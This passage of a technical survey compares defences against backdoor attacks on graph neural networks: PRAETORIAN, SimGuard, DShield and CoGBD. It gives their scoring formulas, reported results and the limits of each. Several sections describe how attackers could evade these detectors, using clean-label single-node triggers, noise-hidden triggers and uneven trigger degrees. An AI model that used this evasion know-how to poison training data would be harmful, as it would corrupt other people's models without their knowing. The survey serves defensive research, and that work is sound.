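The usual split also leaves test nodes with few neighbours. A paper in Cora has four neighbours on average, but if the test graph contains a random fifth of the nodes and only the edges among them, the average falls to 0.8. On OGB-arxiv it falls from about 14 to 2.8, and half of those neighbours carry triggers. With so few neighbours, triggers on Cora can seldom reinforce each other through real edges, but each has hardly any clean neighbours to outweigh. A node in a deployed graph would keep all its neighbours, so it should be harder to attack than in these tests.

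Spillover can make a defence, as well as an attack, look more effective than it is. If unlearning has turned the trigger into evidence against the target class, each triggered neighbour pushes a node further from that class, and the measured ASR falls below what an attacker would achieve by triggering a single node. Triggering one test node at a time, or only nodes too far apart to influence each other, would remove this distortion, and would require more runs of the model but no retraining.

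## Other signals for detecting graph backdoors

Random edge dropping can miss a trigger that has many edges, and it nearly always misses one that has none. Other defences look for different signs of an attack. PRAETORIAN, which Yang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, checks both how easily a model can reconstruct a node's features from the surrounding graph and how much the neighbours' predictions change when the defender hides those features.

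To change the prediction for a node, a trigger has to outweigh the node's clean neighbours. An attacker can do this with a few very influential trigger nodes or with many that work together. Yang and colleagues expect that a defender can detect influential nodes by hiding them, and can detect larger triggers because their parts can be predicted from one another.

### Nodes that are easy to reconstruct

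For the internal-correlation score, the defender hides the features of a random 10% of nodes and trains an autoencoder to fill them in from the rest of the graph. After training, the defender hides each node in turn and calculates

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x'_i)\big)^{3}}$$

where $x_i$ holds the node's true features and $x'_i$ the reconstruction. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000, so the exponent greatly magnifies differences among well-reconstructed nodes.

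An attacker repeats much the same trigger dozens or hundreds of times, so the autoencoder learns the pattern and can predict one trigger node from the others. Unusually good reconstruction can therefore indicate a trigger. The outlier filter OD instead deletes nodes that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. It misses DPGBA's triggers because they look like ordinary nodes, but they are still unusually predictable.

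A single-node trigger should be harder to catch. Once the defender hides it, no other part of the trigger remains to reconstruct it from.

### Nodes that change their neighbours' predictions

For the external-influence score, the defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, masks the features of node $i$, and runs the classifier again:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_j, \bar{p}_j\big) + \mathrm{JS}\big(p_j, \bar{p}_j\big) \Big]$$

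$N(i)$ contains the neighbours of node $i$, and $p_j$ and $\bar{p}_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after the masking. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both predictions with their average. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, it is symmetric and has an upper limit.

The toy model has four clean neighbours at −1 and a trigger node at +9. If masking sets a node's contribution to zero, masking the trigger lowers the mean from +1 to −0.8 and gives a score of about 0.47. Masking a clean neighbour changes the poisoned node's prediction by only about 0.005 on the same scale.

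RIGBD scores the node that loses its edges, whereas this method scores the node whose features the defender hides. It therefore points to the trigger nodes themselves, but it can also flag clean nodes. If a clean node is another node's only neighbour, hiding its features will change the other node's prediction a lot. Yang and colleagues warn that hubs and members of unusual minorities could cause false alarms.

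### The theorem behind the two scores

Yang and colleagues support the pairing with a theorem. They measure a trigger's influence as the change it makes to the model's scores for the node under attack, then split that change into two parts. External influence is the sum of the effects each trigger node would have alone, and internal correlation is the remainder. Because the two parts add up to the total change, at least one must be at least half as large as that total.

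The proof is correct, but it would work for any quantity split in two. It also doesn't show that the two practical scores measure the two theoretical parts, so the case for using both scores depends on the experiments. Suppose either of a trigger's two nodes raises the target-class score by 1, and both together also raise it by only 1. The theoretical external influence is then 2, larger than the internal correlation of −1. But if the defender masks one trigger node, the other keeps the prediction unchanged, and $S_{\text{ext}}$ stays near zero. PRAETORIAN would have to detect this trigger through the internal score.

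### From scores to suspects

PRAETORIAN first runs its detection procedure with each score separately. For each score, it multiplies the number of suspected poisoned nodes by the number of suspected trigger nodes, and uses the product as that score's weight when it adds the scores together. On PubMed, replacing this scheme with equal weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.91% to 8.24% for SBA and from 2.24% to 9.55% for DPGBA. The risk of the scheme is that a score gets more weight if it flags more nodes, whether or not they are poisoned.

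Most high scores belong to trigger nodes, which have no labels. PRAETORIAN therefore raises the combined scores to at least the third power and passes them along the edges, so that each labelled node receives scores from its neighbours. It ignores edges between training nodes during this step to keep high scores from spreading to clean nodes.

PRAETORIAN first tests whether the resulting scores form two separate groups. If they don't, it flags no nodes and leaves the normally trained model unchanged, whereas RIGBD always flags at least one node. If they do, PRAETORIAN sorts the labelled nodes by score, looks at the top 10%, and flags those above the largest drop between one node and the next. With scores of 9.1, 8.7, 8.2, 2.0 and 1.9, it would flag the first three.

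PRAETORIAN uses labels only after applying the cutoff. A class counts as a target class if at least five nodes above the cutoff carry its label, and several classes can qualify at once. This minimum prevents a single stray clean node from deciding the target class, which can happen in RIGBD. It also means that PRAETORIAN misses any attack with fewer than five poisoned nodes, though so few would rarely be enough to plant a backdoor. If only one class qualifies, the defence continues down the list and collects more nodes with that label until it reaches a short run of other labels. It then searches around the suspect nodes for their trigger nodes.

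The final classifier trains normally on the graph without the suspects and unlearns the target class on both the poisoned nodes and the trigger nodes, whereas RIGBD can unlearn it only on the poisoned nodes.

A test on PubMed shows how much the cutoff matters. When Yang and colleagues simply flagged the most suspicious 1% of nodes as triggers, they caught 97% of the poisoned nodes, but only 19% of the nodes they suspected were actually poisoned. The attack still succeeded 65.84% of the time, compared with 1.03% for the full method. By contrast, RIGBD's unlearning once succeeded when RIGBD had found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. A short, accurate list of suspected nodes seems to work better than a long one that includes nearly all the poisoned nodes.

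### PRAETORIAN's results

With PRAETORIAN, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.55% across four attacks and four graphs, compared with 85.01% without a defence. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, 0.62 percentage points below that of a GCN trained on clean graphs. The highest ASR was 3.67%, for UGBA on PubMed. On average, PRAETORIAN found 94.57% of the poisoned nodes and 91.20% of the trigger nodes, and more than 98% of the nodes it flagged were correctly flagged. Detection was weakest for SBA and GTA on PubMed, where PRAETORIAN missed about 30% and 24% of the trigger nodes respectively, but the ASR stayed below 1%.

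All these figures come from the team that designed the defence, and the paper gives averages over five runs without error bars. RIGBD also had near-zero ASRs in its own designers' tests. The ASR here excludes test nodes that already belong to the target class, so it does not measure whether unlearning has turned the trigger into evidence against that class.

PRAETORIAN is also slow, because it has to hide each node separately. Calculating its scores took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv, where RIGBD's random dropping takes a fraction of a second. The delay hardly matters if the owner retrains the model once a month.

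### What each score misses

Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments with only one of the two scores. These are some of the ASRs:

| Attack | Graph | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 95.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| GTA | Flickr | 60.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | PubMed | 54.40% | 4.08% | 3.67% |
| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% |
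| DPGBA | PubMed | 3.72% | 88.13% | 2.24% |
| DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |
| SBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.03% | 48.64% | 0.03% |

The ASR averaged about 16% with internal correlation alone and 25% with external influence alone across all 16 combinations of attack and graph. When either signal fails, it often misses every trigger. On OGB-arxiv, internal correlation detected none of GTA's triggers, and external influence detected none of DPGBA's.

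DPGBA connects all its trigger nodes to one another, so the pattern survives when the defender masks one of them. The same redundancy makes removing single edges less effective. GTA's triggers on OGB-arxiv have one node each, which gives the autoencoder no usable signal but makes that node's influence easy to measure.

UGBA doesn't fit this account. Yang and colleagues describe its triggers on OGB-arxiv as single nodes too, yet the internal score detected them and the external score missed them completely. The autoencoder may be learning that UGBA's triggers resemble one another across the graph, which would make even a lone trigger node predictable, but that wouldn't explain why masking the node had so little effect. The case for combining the scores is therefore stronger than the explanation of when each one works.

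### Attacks built to evade PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence, which few earlier papers on graph backdoors did. The most successful at a low cost in accuracy used single-node triggers on nodes that already belonged to the target class. A single node has no internal pattern, and with a correct label the prediction changes little when the defender hides the trigger. The table shows the results on Cora:

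| Trigger | Poisoned nodes | ASR without a defence | ASR with PRAETORIAN | Poisoned nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | 10 | 53.74% | 18.09% | 28% |
| DPGBA | 40 | 66.96% | 0.44% | 60.5% |
| UGBA | 10 | 92.18% | 6.76% | 84% |
| UGBA | 40 | 93.69% | 0.44% | 97% |
| Both objectives | 10 | 21.57% | 13.91% | 20% |
| Both objectives | 40 | 31.74% | 6.87% | 54% |

The 18.09% is the highest ASR in these tests, and some of it may not be due to a backdoor, since DPGBA's realistic triggers can mislead even a model trained on clean data. Poisoning more nodes only helped the defender, because more copies of the trigger made it easier to recognise.

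These attacks are clean-label versions of older methods. Yang and colleagues say they found no public code for attacks designed to work with correct labels. Their UGBA variant is surprisingly strong. In the BA-Logic paper, a clean-label UGBA scored only 15.29% with ten poisoned nodes on Cora, so the two versions must differ a great deal. BA-Logic trains its triggers to dominate the prediction, which might make it easier to detect through external influence, but this test doesn't settle that.

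A second approach hides the pattern in noise. The attacker takes SBA's random triggers, adds Gaussian noise 30 times the normal spread of the features, and links every trigger node to the target node. This can evade PRAETORIAN, but on Cora, reaching an attack success rate of 80% required at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten points on average.

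Accuracy fell much less on PubMed, by as little as two points, although a similar ASR required about 640 poisoned nodes or 50 nodes per trigger. Evasion therefore does not always reduce accuracy by ten points. The better protection is probably that such attacks are easy to detect by other means. A PubMed paper has four or five neighbours on average, so 50 new ones would stand out, and an outlier filter such as OD should detect the extreme features.

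In another test, the attacker knew the whole defence and trained DPGBA's generator against a copy of it. Without a defence, the ASR was 98.09%, but clean accuracy was only 71.56%. PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR to zero. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the initial scoring, but the third still had a high score, which spread along the edges and exposed the other two.

Attacks that weakened the triggers in the training graph and used them at full strength in the test graph also failed to evade the defence. The attacker deleted between 50% and 90% of the trigger nodes from the training data, depending on the setting, and shrank the features of the rest, but the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence was zero in all five settings. For attacks with several target classes, the ASR after the defence was 0.0% for DPGBA and 2.2% for UGBA, as expected from the grouping by label.

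None of the attacks in the paper changes only a node's own features. An attack like that would have no separate trigger node to detect. The altered features would probably be harder to reconstruct from the node's neighbours, which lowers the internal score. PRAETORIAN would therefore depend on the poisoned node having an unusual effect on its neighbours.

### Triggers that resemble one another

SimGuard tests directly for repetition among trigger nodes. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the trigger nodes that GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attach to different nodes of the same graph. On Cora, almost all of GTA's and DPGBA's trigger nodes had nearly identical features, even though both attacks are supposed to tailor each trigger. UGBA's trigger nodes varied more but still resembled one another much more than clean nodes do.

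In the toy model, the same trigger features work best for every node, so a generator may gain little from varying them. DPGBA's objective even rewards triggers that make nodes alike.

Trigger nodes also tend to have the same number of edges. On PubMed, every trigger node attached directly to a poisoned node had a degree of 1 with GTA and UGBA and 3 with DPGBA. SimGuard uses this regularity in its first test. It runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, on the node features and treats a cluster as a set of triggers if the variance of its members' degrees is below about 0.001. The degree check is needed on graphs such as OGB-arxiv, where clean nodes also have similar features.

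For triggers that don't form a tight cluster, such as UGBA's, a second test measures how far each node lies from a sample of $m$ clean nodes:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert x - y_i \rVert_1}{\lVert x \rVert_1 + \lVert y_i \rVert_1}$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature vector of a clean node, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of a vector's entries. SimGuard sorts the nodes by $G$ and splits them at the largest gap. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on vector length. The enlarged trigger from the earlier example, with features $(9, 27)$, is at a distance of 0.85 from a clean node at $(-1, 3)$. A trigger of normal length at $(1, 3)$ is at a distance of 0.25 from the same node.

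The defender then trains a separate detector on the triggers found and on nodes that appear clean. The detector learns embeddings that place triggers close together and far from clean nodes. The defender can run it on new graphs to remove triggers before classification, which also protects against realistic triggers that would fool a clean model. Zhang and colleagues had rejected a detector of this kind, partly because the nodes of a trigger can look harmless individually. SimGuard looks only for the trigger nodes attached directly to the node under attack, and removing these disconnects the rest of the trigger.

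Liu and colleagues also propose a stricter measure of success. In most papers, a defence succeeds if a triggered node doesn't end up in the target class. Their defence recovery rate measures how often triggered nodes return to the class they would have received without the attack. By this standard, a model fails if it moves a robotics paper from the target class "databases" to "theory".

The degree check looks easy to evade. If 40 trigger nodes each have one edge, giving one of them a second edge raises the variance to 0.024, far above the cutoff. UGBA's trigger nodes on Cora already have a variance of 0.45. The distance test could still catch such attacks, but DPGBA's triggers are designed to stay close to ordinary nodes, so a DPGBA attack with slightly uneven degrees might evade both tests. A defender could raise the cutoff, at the risk of deleting clean clusters. Training a generator to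 vary its triggers would directly reduce the uniformity that the check relies on, although it might make each trigger less effective.

### Labels that don't match the content

A relabelled node's label contradicts its words and citations. *DShield*, which Yu, Ma and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, detects this contradiction by training two models. One learns from the labels, including the false ones, while the other ignores labels and learns representations that stay similar when a few edges or features are deleted.

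Suppose an attacker labels a robotics paper "databases". The model trained on labels learns to place it among the databases papers, because the trigger tells it to. The label-free model leaves it near other robotics papers. DShield measures the difference for every pair of nodes $u$ and $v$ with the same label:

$$D(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\; \lVert a_u - a_v \rVert^2 - \lVert b_u - b_v \rVert^2\Big)$$

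where $a$ stands for the label-free representations and $b$ for those learned from labels. If the false databases paper is at a squared distance of 9 from a real one in the label-free model and 1 in the other, the discrepancy is 8. For two real databases papers, both distances should be small.

Clean-label attacks leave no such contradiction. To detect them, DShield uses gradients to find the features that support each node's label, compresses these features to a few dimensions with UMAP, and compares the nodes again. Poisoned nodes stand out because the model relies on the same altered features in all of them.

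DShield adds the two sets of distances, giving more weight to the set that varies more. It then clusters the nodes within each class to find one group containing more than half of them, and marks every node outside that group as suspect. To avoid flagging ordinary nodes in every class, DShield scores each class for suspicion and acts only on classes with unusual scores.

In its final training step, DShield subtracts the logarithm of the suspects' loss, weighted by $\gamma$, instead of the loss itself. For a single suspect with a target-class probability of $p$, the downward push is $\gamma(1-p)/(-\ln p)$, which falls from about $0.95\gamma$ at $p = 0.9$ to $0.21\gamma$ at $p = 0.01$. In RIGBD the push grows as $p$ falls, so DShield's version should be less likely to turn the trigger into evidence against the target class.

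Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on node classifiers. These results include the weakest cases against a GCN:

| Attack | Type | Graph | ASR without a defence | ASR with DShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | added nodes, false labels | Cora | 97.51% | 1.33% |
| EBA | changed features, false labels | Cora | 71.81% | 2.95% |
| GCBA | changed features, correct labels | Cora | 81.74% | 1.11% |
| PerCBA | changed features, correct labels | PubMed | 100.00% | 8.09% |
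| SBA | added nodes, false labels | PubMed | 62.84% | 35.91% |
| TRAP | tailored triggers, false labels | PubMed | 48.34% | 45.77% |
| GB-FGSM | one added node, false labels | OGB-arxiv | 82.91% | 35.72% |

Despite the two high figures on PubMed, DShield may have removed most of the backdoor there and left errors that any model would make. In four of five tests with other attacks on that graph, a model trained without poisoned nodes still put 38% to 40% of triggered nodes in the target class. This explanation is less convincing for GB-FGSM on OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, so an ordinary error is less likely to fall in the target class.

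In most tests against a GCN, clean accuracy fell by less than one point or rose, and the largest drop was 3.6 points, for GCBA on Cora. When Yu and colleagues left out UMAP, the ASR of GCBA on Cora rose to 74.54%. With a simpler version of the label-free training, UGBA's ASR reached 63.84%. The two signals therefore have separate functions, much as PRAETORIAN's do. On whole graphs, an adapted version of the defense cut the ASR of random triggers on a set of proteins from 100% to zero.

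DShield assumes that an attacker poisons no more than half of the labelled nodes in a class. This assumption is usually safe, but BA-Logic's main attack on Cora altered the surroundings of about half the target class. BA-Logic also poses a problem for DShield because it keeps the labels correct and doesn't change the poisoned nodes' own features, whereas both clean-label attacks in the table change those features. An attack that combines correct labels with added nodes might leave only weak traces in either set of distances.

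### Features that don't match the neighbourhood

CoGBD, the defence of Pan and colleagues, looks for one effect that added nodes and changed features have in common. They define the feature homophily of node $v$ as

$$H(v) = \cos\Big(x_v,\; \operatorname{avg}_{u \in N(v)} x_u\Big)$$

A trigger node usually differs from the node it joins, and changed features usually differ from those of the neighbours. Both should lower $H$. Pan and colleagues measured these averages:

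| Nodes | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GTA trigger nodes | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DPGBA trigger nodes | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| UGBA trigger nodes | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Poisoned by GTA | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Poisoned by DPGBA | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Poisoned by UGBA | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned by SPEAR | 0.12 | 0.09 |

CoGBD trains a model to reconstruct each node's features from its local neighbourhood, rather than using $H$ directly. It flags the nodes with the largest reconstruction errors and unlearns them with the individual weights described earlier. On OGB-arxiv, this kept the ASR below 3% for all four attacks, including SPEAR, which RIGBD hardly affected.

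UGBA evades the similar test used by Prune, and its trigger nodes also score close to clean ones here, averaging 0.80 against 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. The figure of 0.16 on Cora is odd because Dai and colleagues set UGBA's similarity threshold to 0.5 on that graph. A generator that met the threshold would produce trigger nodes with a higher $H$ than clean nodes.

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that *any* effective attack lowers the average $H$ of poisoned nodes. This seems to need further assumptions, since an attacker can include similarity to the neighbours in the objective, as Xia and colleagues' clean-label attack already does. The theorem is better read as a description of the attacks that Pan and colleagues measured.

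PRAETORIAN and CoGBD also appear to conflict, since PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are unusually easy to reconstruct, while CoGBD flags those that are unusually hard. Both groups report success against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. A node can be unlike its neighbours and still be predictable if the same odd combination occurs often enough for the model to memorise it. Whether triggers are easy or hard to reconstruct probably depends on how many there are, how much they vary and how long the autoencoder trains. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker can repeat identical triggers until an autoencoder reconstructs them well. This would help the attacker evade CoGBD or OD, but would make the triggers easier to detect with PRAETORIAN or SimGuard.

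### Models that rely on different evidence

A graph mixture of experts may resist a backdoor without identifying the poisoned nodes. It trains several GNNs, the experts, and a small network that weights their outputs for each node. If the experts learn to rely on different evidence, a trigger that controls one of them may leave the others unaffected. But they all train on the same poisoned labels, so they may all pick up an easily learned trigger, in which case combining their outputs doesn't help. In tests, BA-Logic kept an ASR of at least 79% against defences that included a combination of many different GNNs, which gives some reason for concern.

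### Comparison of the four detectors

None of the four detectors needs a separate set of clean data or examples of the trigger. The table lists only the attacks considered in each defence's paper, so a defence may not have been tested against a missing type and would not necessarily fail against it.

| Defence | Signal | Attacks covered | Data the defender needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
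| PRAETORIAN | hidden nodes that are easy to reconstruct or strongly affect their neighbours | added nodes, with false or correct labels | poisoned training graph and its labels | training |
| SimGuard | trigger nodes with nearly the same features and degrees | added nodes, with false labels | poisoned training graph; labels only for the final classifier | training and prediction |
| DShield | labels that contradict the content, or reliance on the same few features | added nodes with false labels; changed features with false or correct labels | poisoned training graph and its labels, with at most half of any class poisoned | training |
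| CoGBD | features unlike those of the neighbours | added nodes or changed features, with false labels | poisoned training graph and its labels | training |
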